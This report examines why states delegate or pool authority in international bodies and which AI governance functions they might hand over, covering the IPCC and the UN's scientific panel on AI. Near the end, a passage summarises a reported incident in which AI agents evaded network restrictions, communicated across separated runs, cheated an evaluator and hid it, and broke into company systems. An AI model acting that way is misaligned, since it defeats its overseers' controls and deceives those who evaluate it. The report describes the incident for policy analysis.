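# Which AI governance powers states have reason to pool internationally

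## What does it mean for states to pool or delegate authority?

Governments handle most problems that cross borders by exchanging promises, and each state judges for itself whether it has kept its own. Sometimes they go further and give part of the decision to an international body. For example, an international court rules on a boundary, inspectors visit chemical plants, or the European Central Bank sets interest rates for countries that used to set their own. The large legal and political science literature on these transfers bears on the newer question of whether states might ever transfer any of their powers over artificial intelligence (AI).

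Those powers apply mostly to models and the hardware behind them. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Compute is the chips and processing that developers use to train and run AI models. Officials have to examine a frontier model itself to learn what it can do, but they can start with compute to find out who could be building one, because large stocks of chips fill buildings and draw a lot of power.

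### Delegation and pooling

States delegate authority when they grant it to a separate body that can then decide or act on its own. A clear example is the United Nations Secretariat, which consists of staff and has no seats for states. Its head, the Secretary-General, can set up working groups on matters from Internet governance to the protection of civilians in war.

States pool authority when they make decisions jointly among themselves and no single member has a veto. The UN Security Council works this way for ten of its fifteen members. Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, observe that the Council can act over the objection of any member without a veto, and its binding resolutions then bind that member too. The five permanent members, including the United States and China, can block a resolution and so have given up far less authority. Used loosely,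 "pooling" also covers delegation.

Delegating and pooling authority carry different risks for a state. A separate body may follow its own agenda, whereas under pooling the other governments may outvote the state on something it cares about. Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, tested whether organisations that delegate more also pool more. They scored 72 international organisations as they stood in 2010, using up to 70 items of institutional detail, and found essentially no correlation (0.02). At the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping safety, member governments vote on new conventions by simple majority, while the staff of about 300 mostly provide secretarial support. The Andean Community, a South American trade bloc, has the opposite arrangement. Its secretariat drafts legislation and can take a member state to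 the bloc's court, but every member can veto final decisions. The South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation scored zero on both delegation and pooling.

Membership size and breadth of tasks explained part of the variation. Organisations with many members tended to have more delegation and more pooling. Those with a broad range of tasks had more delegation but less pooling. Hooghe and Marks suggest that governments keep their vetoes in these organisations because a broad remit affects domestic politics in more areas. The data cover a single year and include no AI organisation. If the pattern carried over, though, an AI body with a wide mandate would get a capable secretariat more easily than majority voting.

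### Eight kinds of authority

Bradley and Kelley use "delegation" in a wider sense that includes pooling, to mean any grant of authority by two or more states to an international body. Their key distinction is between such a grant and a mere promise. In the UN convention on migrant workers, the first seventy-one articles contain promises about how states will treat people, and only the later ones set up a committee, whose authority states can accept to varying degrees. A Group of Seven summit involves hardly any delegation, because the leaders who meet there have given the group no authority in advance. Similarly, governments that promised one another to test their frontier models would have delegated nothing until they gave a common body the job of running or checking the tests.

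Bradley and Kelley sort grants of authority into eight types.

| Type | What the body may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative | Make or amend treaties, or issue binding directives | The Security Council passes binding resolutions on peace and security |
| Adjudicative | Decide disputes, with or without binding force | The International Court of Justice rules on disputes between states |
| Regulatory | Write rules that interpret an existing treaty or fill its gaps | World Trade Organization (WTO) members can adopt binding interpretations by a three-fourths vote |
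| Monitoring and enforcement | Check whether states keep their commitments, and respond if they do not | The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects sites |
| Agenda-setting | Formally propose measures, or keep them off the table | The European Commission alone can propose European Union laws |
| Research and advice | Gather information and make non-binding recommendations | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses climate research |
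| Implementation | Spend money and run programmes | The World Bank lends for development projects |
| Redelegation | Pass authority on to another body | The European Commission handed accounting standards to a private board |

One body often holds several of these kinds of authority, and the borders between them are not always clear. The border between legislative and regulatory authority matters in practice because a country's own law may require a particular domestic procedure for new treaty commitments, while rules under an existing treaty can sometimes take effect without ratification. An AI treaty whose technical annex needed revising every few months would soon raise the question of whether each revision required ratification. Monitoring authority covers the widest range, from receiving states' voluntary reports to sending inspectors whom states must admit, and from only collecting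 and circulating information to declaring a state in breach.

Guzman and Landsidle (2008), in *The Myth of International Delegation*, object that the definition is wide enough to make every country at the Olympics a delegator, since the International Olympic Committee awards the medals. The objection has merit, because a definition this wide is only useful together with a measure of how much authority a body has received. Bradley and Kelley provide such a measure.

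### How much authority a body has

Bradley and Kelley's measure has two parts, legal effect and independence. Legal effect depends on whether decisions bind and whether anyone can enforce them. The Security Council ranks high because it can issue binding resolutions and back them with sanctions and even force. WTO rulings also bind, but they are enforced only through the threat of trade sanctions by the state that won the case. The International Court of Justice is weaker still, because its judgments bind the parties but it has no means of enforcing them. A winning state can turn to the Security Council, but the Council had never enforced a judgment when Bradley and Kelley wrote.

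An international body's non-binding standards can still constrain governments. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a joint body of two UN agencies, publishes voluntary international food standards. A WTO agreement then made those standards the presumptive rule, so a government that wants stricter ones must produce scientific evidence of a risk. The European Union lost a case over beef hormones on this issue. Voluntary AI standards could plausibly gain force in the same way if a trade agreement referred to them.

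An international body is independent to the extent that states cannot steer it once it exists. A vague mandate gives it more independence than a precise one. The Security Council, for example, gains powers when it finds a "threat to the peace", and the Council itself decides what counts as one. A body can also be more independent of some members than of others. The United States has strong controls over the World Bank that many other members lack.

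### Agents, trustees and the controls states keep

Much of this research borrows its vocabulary from economics. A principal grants authority to an agent, which acts on the principal's behalf. Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, in *Delegation under anarchy* (2006), add that the grant must be conditional and revocable. They call it shirking when an agent puts in too little effort, and slippage when it bends policy towards its own preferences. The harm to the principal is agency loss. Hawkins and colleagues include in it whatever the principal spends on drawing up the contract and supervising the agent, so some agency loss can occur even when the agent is perfectly loyal.

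They also distinguish discretion, the leeway a principal writes into the mandate, from autonomy, the room for independent action that remains once all controls are in place. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had plenty of discretion over which sites to visit and how to collect evidence, but little autonomy, because the United States and other Security Council members kept pressing them for particular results. The text of a mandate is therefore a poor guide to how freely those working under it can act.

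Some bodies are better described as trustees than as agents. A trustee, such as a court or a central bank, receives authority because those who appointed it cannot easily steer it. Tight control protects the principal of an ordinary agent, but it defeats the purpose of a trustee. If a government can dismiss a judge over an unwelcome ruling, for example, the other side has little reason to accept the court. Iran and the United States followed this reasoning when they set up their joint claims tribunal, which they funded so that it could work as independently as possible. Bradley and Kelley explain that by paying in advance, states limit their own ability to interfere.

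States that pool or delegate authority still usually keep some control through appointments, budgets, overrides and exit. Governments can reserve the power to hire and fire an organisation's staff, and in one-off arbitrations the states in dispute typically choose some of the judges. States can also withhold resources. In the 1990s the United States refused to pay its UN dues until the organisation reformed, and a peacekeeping mission that the Security Council has ordered cannot deploy unless individual states volunteer troops. States can keep an override by requiring members to approve decisions or by giving national institutions priority, as when national courts displace the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction over a case.

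A state's last resort is to leave, and how easily it can do so depends on what else it would lose. The United States withdrew in 2005 from a protocol on settling disputes over consular relations, which it could drop without leaving anything larger. Leaving the European Court of Human Rights is harder because participation comes with membership of the Council of Europe. An AI body would presumably also be harder to leave if membership brought trade benefits or access to chips.

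### How common delegation is

The best-known figures come from the political scientist Barbara Koremenos, who drew a random sample from the UN Treaty Series, where UN members must register their agreements. Guzman and Landsidle put the sample at nearly one hundred agreements. *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?* (Koremenos 2008) found that almost half of international agreements delegate something. States most often delegated dispute settlement, frequently to an existing arbitration tribunal or court.

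The sample described in *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2009) covers agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security up to the end of 1986. It includes no informal agreements, and the coders worked from treaty texts, which may differ from practice. In this sample, having a superpower among the signatories made no difference to whether an agreement delegated authority, a result of some interest for AI.

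Guzman and Landsidle interpret the same data more skeptically. None of the agreements let a third party make rules beyond those already in the text. Seven let the member states do so together, possibly only by unanimous vote. Guzman and Landsidle argue that, outside the European Union and the Security Council, states have delegated very little authority that matters, and most of it is technical or tightly constrained. They were writing against American fears of world government, which gave them a reason to play down delegation, but that motive is hard to credit for the absence of outside rule-makers from the sample. The absence is also compatible with Koremenos's headline figure, since states delegate often but mostly in small amounts.

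Later work from Koremenos's project, *(Re)discovering the continent* (2016), reports that just over half of the agreements in the sample provide for monitoring, though this may mean only that states report on themselves. Intergovernmental organisations have a formal role in monitoring 63 percent of disarmament agreements, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements. The average agreement contains a withdrawal clause and creates no intergovernmental body. On this record, it would be fairly ordinary for states to set up an international body to settle disputes about AI or monitor compliance, but very unusual for them to let one write binding rules on its own.

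The terms can also change after an organisation is founded. *Scale, Community and the Design of International Organisations* (Lenz, 2018) found that around four in five of the 76 organisations it studied changed between 1950 and 2010 in how they delegate or pool authority.

### The functions at issue in AI

States could in principle move seven AI oversight functions to an international body. In rough order of how much control they would give up, these are:

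- **Assessing evidence.** A panel reviews the research on what AI systems can do and what risks they carry. This is research and advice.
- **Testing models.** A common body runs its own tests on frontier models. That remains research and advice while the results only inform governments, and becomes monitoring once they settle whether a developer has met an agreed rule.
- **Incident warning.** Governments report serious AI accidents or misuse to a centre that alerts the others, which is monitoring in its lightest form.
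- **Setting and enforcing standards.** A body writes safety requirements for developers and acts against those who ignore them. Here regulatory authority joins enforcement.
- **Inspection.** Outsiders enter data centres or examine records of how their owners have used the compute. This is monitoring with physical access.
- **Adjudication.** A court or panel decides whether a state has broken an AI agreement.
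- **Licensing or halting.** An authority decides whether a developer may train or release a frontier model, and can stop one already in use. The closest match among the eight types is legislative authority backed by enforcement. Bradley and Kelley count the Security Council's power to authorise military force as legislative, because it makes lawful what the UN Charter otherwise forbids, and a licence for a frontier model would work in the same way.

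## Why would a government give up power it could keep?

A government needs no other state's permission to test or license the frontier models that companies build on its territory. Hawkins and colleagues describe delegation as the last in a series of choices. A state first chooses whether to act alone, as the United States did with its 1930 tariff, or to adjust its policy together with others. If it cooperates, it can still keep its powers and carry out the common policy through its own laws, as states did when they restricted the chemicals that deplete the ozone layer. Delegating to an international body makes sense only if a government expects more from it than from either alternative.

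### What governments hope to gain

The oldest explanation is that politicians lack the expertise to write detailed rules for a technical field and keep them up to date, so they leave the job to specialists. Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, doubts that this explanation is enough, because elected politicians write very detailed tax laws and ministries can hire specialists. For AI, how strong this objection is probably depends on the country. A government with a well-staffed testing institute has little need for an international one, but a government without its own may have no other way to learn what a frontier model can do.

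A common body can also make coordination easier. Legislators find it easier to agree on a broad aim than on the details, which reveal who will bear the burden, so they save time by leaving the details to an agency. Agreement among states gets harder as more of them take part. A single government will struggle to find out what a hundred others would accept, but a secretariat can collect that information for all of them. Hooghe and Marks add that a secretariat that controls the order of votes can stop a deal from collapsing when some states try to win others over with a rival proposal.

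Governments may also want someone else to enforce their promises to one another. Majone gives the example of an agreement to fine industrial polluters heavily. If each government enforces the agreement at home, each will be tempted to go easy on its own firms, and the others cannot easily tell whether it has, because enforcement involves so much technical judgement. He uses this to explain why members of the European Union gave the European Commission more power over the environment than their common market required. Cross-border pollution was not reason enough, in his view, because governments could have dealt with it through ordinary agreements. Governments that promised to hold their leading AI developers to a common safety rule would face a similar temptation.

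Some governments delegate to bind their successors. Under international law, a treaty survives even a radical change of government. Hathaway (2008), in *International Delegation and State Sovereignty*, points out that treaties would be nearly useless otherwise. Two states that have settled a border can stop garrisoning it and start building there, but only if each trusts the other's next government to respect the line. Some governments also appear to delegate for a less admirable reason, to push through reforms they could not pass on their own. Hathaway cites research finding that a government is more likely to seek an agreement with the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends on condition that governments change their policies, when more domestic actors can block legislation.

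States delegate dispute settlement more often than any other task in the treaty sample described earlier, presumably because neither side will accept the other's verdict. Koremenos also found that states turned to outside bodies more when an agreement had many dissimilar parties, and when enforcement or uncertainty was a problem.

Finally, a government may give up power to avoid blame for unpopular decisions. According to a study that Hathaway cites, IMF demands in the mid-1970s helped the Italian government and trade unions get their own supporters to accept an unpopular economic programme. A government that wanted to restrain a popular AI company at home might similarly want an international rule to blame. But Majone notes that the more a politician leaves to an agency, the less certain the result, so a cautious politician should prefer to delegate narrowly.

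### Efficiency and credibility

Majone thinks that saving time and avoiding blame partly explain delegation, but neither explains why European governments now delegate to independent regulators so often when they seldom did in the past. His explanation is that governments want to make credible commitments, which are promises that others believe because breaking them would be difficult or damaging. Elected governments are poor at making such promises because they hold office for only a few years, gain little from policies whose benefits come after the next election, and cannot stop a new majority from reversing what they did.

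Public utilities illustrate the problem of time inconsistency, in which the policy that is best to announce today is not the one the government will want to carry out later. A water company spends heavily on pipes that it cannot move or use for anything else. Before the company invests, the government wants to promise a fair price. Once the pipes are in the ground, it is tempted to win votes by forcing the price below cost. Companies can see this coming and invest too little. American cities regulated their own utilities throughout the nineteenth century, but between 1907 and 1922 nearly thirty states created utility commissions. Some economic historians think the purpose was to stop cities from imposing rules that would scare off investors.

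Credibility matters even more across borders. A government can use coercion to enforce an unconvincing policy at home, though doing so has drawbacks. It has no such power over foreign governments or firms, so it has to convince them.

Majone (2001), in *Two Logics of Delegation*, separates delegation for efficiency from delegation for credibility. Governments delegate for efficiency to gain expertise or make decisions with less effort, and for credibility to police mutual promises or bind their successors. The two purposes call for opposite designs. For efficiency, a government wants an agent who shares its aims, but for credibility it needs a trustee who will refuse it when it is tempted to break its commitments, such as a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the finance minister does. *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* makes the related argument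 that constitutional rules can make cooperation between countries easier by letting governments credibly delegate to agents with different objectives.

Legislators do not follow this advice closely. Franchino (2002) examined 601 provisions of European Union legislation, sorted them by Majone's two logics, and compared the powers each gave the Commission with the legal constraints attached. In general, he found that constraints were more closely associated with delegation for credibility, where one would expect fewer of them because the purpose is independence. Apparently the lawmakers wanted both to be believed and to keep control, and governments setting up an AI body might well want the same.

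A body can also end up acting in one role when its legitimacy depends on the other. Skogstad (2008) describes how the European Union's regulators of genetically modified organisms came to act mainly as trustees, although the legitimacy of the process depended on their acting as agents of elected politicians. Scientists still disagreed about the environmental risks at the time, and an AI regulator would probably start with equally disputed science. A panel that only informed governments could remain an ordinary agent, but a body that enforced rules against its members would have to be closer to a trustee.

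### A simple model of delegation

Much of the evidence on delegation so far comes from domestic politics or the European Union, which is unusually integrated. *The logic of delegation to international organizations* (Lake and McCubbins, 2006) concludes that delegation to international bodies closely resembles delegation within states in its causes, structure and effects. If so, the same principal-agent model should apply to both.

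Suppose that the right policy depends on a fact, θ, which the government cannot observe. For example, θ might be how dangerous a new AI model is, which determines how strict the rules should be. The government knows only that θ, on a suitable scale, has mean zero and variance σ². Its loss from choosing policy *p* is (*p* − θ)², so large mistakes are much worse than small ones. Its expected loss is σ² + *p*², so it does best by choosing zero, the average, which leaves an expected loss of σ².

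An agent can observe θ but has a bias, *b*. For example, its staff may like rules *b* units stricter than the government does. Left alone, the agent chooses θ + *b*, which costs the government *b*² whatever θ turns out to be. The government should therefore delegate when

*b*² < σ².

With σ = 3, a government that acts uninformed has an average loss of 9. It does better by delegating to an agent with a bias of 2, which gives a loss of 4, but worse by delegating to one with a bias of 4, which gives a loss of 16.

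The same calculation can account for Majone's point about hired experts. If a national AI institute halved σ to 1.5, the government's expected loss from acting alone would fall to 2.25, and delegating to an agent with a bias of 2 would no longer be worthwhile. Where σ is 3 and *b* is 2, drafting the mandate and supervising the agent could add up to 5 to the government's loss before delegation stopped being worthwhile. If this carries over to AI, the countries with the best national institutes have the least to gain from shared expertise, and they are also the countries whose participation matters most.

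The model treats bias as pure loss, so it can only represent delegation for efficiency. It has no second state that might cheat, which any account of inspection needs. It also assumes that the government knows the agent's bias in advance, whereas real governments have to find out by watching the agent. Before the 1980s, most researchers who studied domestic bureaucracy doubted that politicians could control it. Later studies, many using this kind of model, found that controls such as appointments and budgets make effective oversight possible. Lake and McCubbins add that outside groups such as NGOs can inform governments about what an international body is doing.

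States do not always give less freedom to agents whose aims differ from their own, though that is the basic prediction. *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* (2012) finds that officials who help states design new organisations gain discretion even when they openly oppose what states want.

The model also leaves out voters. Majone argues that elected politicians can transfer their powers to an agency but not their legitimacy, and that this may be the biggest drawback of delegation. Melnick (2025), in *Global Public Goods Provision, Information Dissemination, and Domestic Politics*, uses a different formal model to show that even an international scheme that only publicises countries' voluntary pledges can weaken leaders' domestic political incentives to contribute.

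### When the members want different things

An international body answers to many governments at once. Hawkins and colleagues expect states to delegate less when their preferences differ more, and when the voting rules do not match the real distribution of power. *Delegation of Powers in the European Union* attributes the weakness of the EU's agencies to the lack of a single principal. Several institutions compete to design each agency, which ends up under many overlapping controls.

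Awad and Riquelme (2024), in *International Cooperation, Information Transmission, and Delegation*, model how differences between states can prevent delegation. In their model, two states each choose a policy. Each wants its policy to suit its own circumstances and to match the other's, but only the state itself knows its ideal policy. They can choose separately or let an international body choose for both to maximise their average welfare. The body brings the policies closer together, but each state has a reason to exaggerate its position so that both policies end up nearer its own ideal, and delegation strengthens that incentive. To be believed, a state must accept some loss, perhaps by holding up talks. Awad and Riquelme conclude that states delegate only if they are sufficiently aligned and face little uncertainty about each other's preferences.

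The formulas in Awad and Riquelme's *Supplementary Information* can be applied to two states that care equally about getting the policy they prefer and matching each other, and whose ideal policies are 2 units apart. If each knows exactly what the other wants, they will choose policies 0.67 apart on their own, and the body would narrow that gap to 0.4. This cuts each state's loss by only a tenth, from 0.44 to 0.40. When states are unsure of each other's preferences, a state of any given type spends 80 percent more on backing up its claims if the body exists than if it doesn't. Delegation stops being worthwhile when a state's ideal policy might lie more than about 0.26 units on either side of what the other expects. The real limit may be looser, because Awad and Riquelme deliberately study the case in which states spend the most on backing up their claims. They also find that, at intermediate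 levels of uncertainty, states with moderate aims still want to delegate while those with extreme aims do not.

This seems to conflict with Koremenos's finding that states use outside bodies more when they are unlike one another. The difference may arise partly because her sample contains only agreements that states signed, so it misses governments too far apart to agree on anything. A court is also most useful to parties who differ. Together, the two results suggest that states are more inclined to delegate when they disagree about how to apply a rule, and less inclined when they disagree about its purpose.

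### Membership size and policy scope

Hooghe and Marks used scores for 72 organisations to estimate how the number of members and the breadth of the mandate affect what states will accept. They looked at nine matters on which a secretariat might take the initiative, such as drafting the budget or proposing to suspend a member, and six on which members might give up their veto. Each estimate varies one characteristic and holds the others at their averages.

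| Kind of organisation | Secretariat takes the initiative in | Members give up unanimity in |
|---|---|---|
| One policy field, such as the Universal Postal Union | 1 or 2 of 9 matters | 3 or 4 of 6 matters |
| Twenty policy fields, such as the Economic Community of West African States | 4 or 5 of 9 matters | 1 of 6 matters |

Size had the strongest effect on voting. Organisations with three to six members typically required unanimity on everything, while those with global membership dropped it on at least two or three matters, presumably because they could decide very little if every member had a veto. The pattern also held when Hooghe and Marks used figures from 1950, or from an organisation's first years if it was younger. That makes it less likely that an organisation's authority shaped its membership and mandate, rather than the other way round.

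European history shows the trade-off behind these numbers. In 1965 President de Gaulle paralysed the European Community because he feared that other members would outvote France on farm policy. Two decades later Margaret Thatcher's government accepted more majority voting, even though it expected to lose votes on social policy and the environment, because vetoes were blocking the market reforms it wanted. States can also accept majority voting more easily when it poses little threat to their sovereignty. An intergovernmental rail organisation, which had 47 members in 2010, decides by simple majority on technical standards for international traffic. States might treat technical formats for AI the same way, but surely not rules on who may train a frontier model.

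Organisations also delegated less when one member was far more powerful than the rest. Hooghe and Marks expected this, since the strongest state gives up the most freedom under common rules. They measured conventional power, such as military spending and steel production, but the United States and China would be especially powerful members of an AI body on almost any measure. None of the 72 secretariats takes the final decision on policy, budgets or appointments, so an international secretariat that could license AI models by itself would be a departure from this pattern.

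### Is the loss of sovereignty overstated?

Since the 1990s a group of mostly American legal scholars, sometimes called the New Sovereigntists, has argued that international law takes power from domestic lawmakers and gives it to distant officials whom voters cannot remove. Political scientists use the term "sovereignty cost" for the freedom of action, secrecy or domestic authority a state loses by delegating. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who helped popularise the term, applied it to everything from a different outcome on a single issue to basic encroachments on the state. Hathaway considers that too broad, because any international law that changed anything would then impose a sovereignty cost.

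Her main reply to the New Sovereigntists is that states consent to delegation and can nearly always take it back. A member of the World Trade Organization can withdraw, so the organisation's rulings control the member only as long as it agrees. In her view, delegation is often a way of using sovereignty.

Hathaway concedes that consent has weak points. The people who ratify a treaty may not be those who make a country's laws. In the United States, treaties need two-thirds of the Senate and bypass the House of Representatives. Governments also change, sometimes radically, while their treaty obligations continue. Since 1960, 187 states have adopted a total of 261 new constitutions. An international body may extend its powers beyond what states agreed to, and a weak state may not be very free to refuse a strong one. Hathaway thinks domestic reform and withdrawal clauses can deal with much of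 this. Even when a treaty doesn't allow withdrawal, national law often provides a way out. Congress can pass a statute that overrides an earlier treaty inside the United States, although the international obligation remains.

Hathaway is persuasive that the critics exaggerate, but her reply has a drawback, because the easier it is to leave an international body, the less anyone should rely on a promise to obey it. Easy exit does no harm to a government that joins for expertise, but one that joins to make its promises credible needs there to be a penalty for leaving. Hathaway accepts that leaving can carry a penalty, and observes that fear for their reputation can keep states in treaties they no longer support.

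Secrecy is harder to recover than freedom of decision, and it matters more for AI than for most trade disputes. A state can regain its freedom of decision by leaving a court, but expelling inspectors does not remove their knowledge of its data centres. Governments seem to take the drawbacks of delegation seriously. *Informal organizations over time* (2024) reports that states increasingly use informal international organisations, and that one attraction is the limit their design places on how much authority members can delegate.

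### Which AI policies gain from going international

The most systematic attempt to apply this kind of reasoning to AI is by Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*. They use four factors that give states a reason to govern internationally:

- Cross-border externalities are harms or benefits that fall on people in other countries, as when a model trained in one country causes damage in another.
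- Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to the country with the weakest rules.
- Uneven governance capacity means that some governments lack the staff or knowledge to regulate AI well.
- Interoperability is the ability of different countries' rules and standards to work together, without which markets fragment and safety measures may work less well.

Dennis and colleagues applied these factors to nine policy areas and found strong benefits from internationalisation in five of them.

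| Policy area | What it involves | Benefit of internationalising |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-provider oversight | Supervising companies that supply computing power | Strong |
| Content provenance | Tracing where images, text and other media came from | Strong |
| Model evaluations | Testing what models can do and how safely they behave | Strong |
| Incident monitoring | Keeping track of AI accidents and misuse | Strong |
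| Risk management protocols | Procedures for finding and reducing a model's dangers | Strong |
| Data privacy | Protecting personal information | Lower or mixed |
| Data provenance | Recording where training data came from | Lower or mixed |
| Chip distribution | Governing who obtains AI chips | Lower or mixed |
| Bias mitigation | Reducing unfair treatment of particular groups | Lower or mixed |

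The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that collaborated on the study, recommends leaving the four lower-rated areas to national governments or internationalising them less.

These ratings are a reasonable guide to where international action would be useful. Four of the five strong areas also match fairly well with functions states could delegate: testing, incident warning, standards and the inspection of computing facilities. But all four factors are reasons in favour, and none of them covers which governments would consent or what they would have to surrender. Oversight of compute providers and incident monitoring both rate as strong, yet the first could expose a country's most sensitive computing work, while the second might require little more than a report after something has gone wrong. "Internationalising" is also looser than delegating, since it could mean only an exchange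 of promises. The nine areas do not include adjudication or licensing, where states would give up the most.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) discusses the same four problems and some drawbacks of international coordination. Coordination constrains national sovereignty, leaves countries less room to experiment with different rules, and can involve long negotiations between governments with different values.

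### Five questions for each AI function

A fair test has to count both the gains and the losses from giving up a power. Research on delegation suggests five questions to ask about any AI power that states might hand over.

1. **Is there a gain no state can get alone?** The gain might be knowledge that a government lacks or assurance that its rivals are keeping their word. If a national agency or a plain exchange of promises would do as well, there is no reason to delegate.
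2. **Can the body's performance be checked?** Governments will tolerate some bias in an agent if they can see it and correct it. They will be warier of a body whose mistakes come to light only after a disaster, or never.
3. **How much secrecy or discretion is surrendered?** A published assessment takes little from anyone. Access to a frontier model or a military data centre takes a lot, and the state cannot get a secret back by resigning its membership.
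4. **Do the states that matter want similar things?** They need to be close enough in their aims, and sure enough of each other's, for a common decision to beat separate ones. For AI, the states that matter most are those where companies build frontier models or hold large amounts of compute.
5. **Can they override or leave?** An exit makes it easier to join. If the purpose is to make promises credible, it also has to be costly enough that other members do not expect anyone to use it at the first unwelcome decision.

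## Would states let a common body assess the science and test AI models?

Of the seven functions, assessing evidence requires states to give up the least, and governments have done it jointly in other fields for decades. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has reviewed climate research for governments since 1988. Testing AI models requires more than reviewing research does, because testers need access to the models, most of which belong to companies.

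### How governments approve climate science

The IPCC reviews published research and does none of its own. Governments nominate many of the scientists who write its reports. Lead authors prepare the first drafts, which go through two rounds of scientific review, according to *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees*. The assessment reports have involved 782 authors, 66,000 peer-reviewed articles and almost 200,000 review comments, according to *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas*.

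Governments then endorse the result. According to the IPCC (2024), they accept the long underlying report as a whole, without debating its wording. But delegates go through the summary for policymakers, the part most officials are likely to read, line by line until the participating governments agree. Scientists are in the room to make sure that every change stays consistent with the underlying report.

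Endorsing an IPCC report doesn't oblige a government to do anything. The IPCC describes options for responding to climate change without recommending one, so a government can accept the science and still reject a target. The government also gets a say over wording that other governments may later quote in negotiations. In return, the scientists get a text that governments have agreed to sentence by sentence and cannot easily disown.

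### Does government approval change the content?

Some critics complain that approval produces summaries *by* policymakers. Mach, Freeman and colleagues tested this in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (2016) by comparing the drafts and final versions of eight summaries from two rounds of assessment. All eight grew, by 17 to 53 percent. In the summary they knew best, on the impacts of climate change, they counted 886 revisions. The scientists made 598 of these before the final meeting, after governments had sent written comments, most often to improve clarity, rigour or explanation. The 288 revisions made at the meeting more often concerned policy relevance, examples and emphasis. Mach and colleagues judged the purpose of each revision themselves, so they may have counted some political edits as clarifications.

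Politically sensitive material did worse. In the same round's summary on cutting emissions, a section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233, and three figures showing emissions for countries grouped by region or income were removed.

Governments do not always get their way, though. In 2013 China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed a passage on the carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming passes a given limit. According to *Changing climate change*, the scientists had heard about the opposition in advance and prepared for it when they wrote the underlying chapter. The passage was the last part of the summary to win approval. The text on cumulative emissions grew from 145 words to 275 in the process, according to word counts by Mach and colleagues.

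The 2023 summary is a less reassuring case. Delegates from 195 countries spent a week editing it, and EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that large emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, weakened its message. The evidence as a whole suggests that governments mostly leave the physical findings alone and fight over passages about who is responsible and what to do. In a similar process for AI, passages that criticise a particular country's companies would probably be most at risk.

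Approval also takes time. An IPCC assessment cycle lasts six to seven years, and a report on frontier models would be useless after that long. In 2025 governments could not agree on a timeline for the next IPCC reports. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), many wanted them ready for a 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement, while others wanted more time to study the drafts.

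### The UN's scientific panel on AI

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus to create a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the Panel a narrow mandate to synthesise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, excluding military uses. The Panel publishes a yearly report, which must be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and can add shorter briefs when it sees a need. The report goes to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum for governments, companies and other groups.

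An open call for members drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General chose 40 candidates for their expertise and for regional and gender balance, with no more than two of any nationality. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest.

The General Assembly appointed the scientific panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the United States requested the vote, calling the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, and that it and Paraguay voted against the list. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.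 WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that Russia, China and American allies voted in favour. Two Americans and two Chinese scientists sit on the Panel.

Unlike the IPCC, the Panel does not need governments to approve what it writes. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, recalls that developing countries wanted governments to have a loose role in guiding the Panel, and that richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. He negotiated for the developing countries' bloc, so he was a party to the dispute. Governments also could not agree on detailed working rules, and left the Panel to write its own.

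The Panel looks more like a trustee than an agent, which is odd for a body that only gives advice. Governments probably risk little by granting it independence when its findings bind nobody. They also kept other controls. They appoint the members, and the General Assembly can reconsider the Panel's terms at a review in its 2027–28 session. The resolution provides no new money, so the Panel depends on existing UN resources and voluntary donations.

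### What the Panel has published

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which advises governments, first met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July. One of its main findings is that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

The speed of the work had drawbacks. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the Panel for presenting a consensus when its mandate was to document disagreements as well. The Panel named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions. It also warned that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet relied heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about what AI can do. Dignum sat on the UN advisory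 body that recommended creating the Panel, so this criticism comes from someone who wanted it to exist. Oweke adds that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies.

The first brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, came out in September 2026 and dealt with a single incident. Between May and July, AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision) got around network restrictions while OpenAI was training and evaluating them on cybersecurity tasks. They communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. The Panel finds that stopping these agents does not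 show that people will keep control of more capable ones. It gives no probability for a severe loss of control and makes no recommendations.

The brief might never have appeared in this form under IPCC rules. It examines a failure at a leading American company only about two months after the events, and one government's objection can stall a summary that needs consensus. But the Panel has no power to examine OpenAI's systems itself, so it had to work from the two companies' disclosures, an investigation by the testing organisation METR, and other research. It would have had little to assess if the companies had kept quiet.

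### A report without a UN mandate

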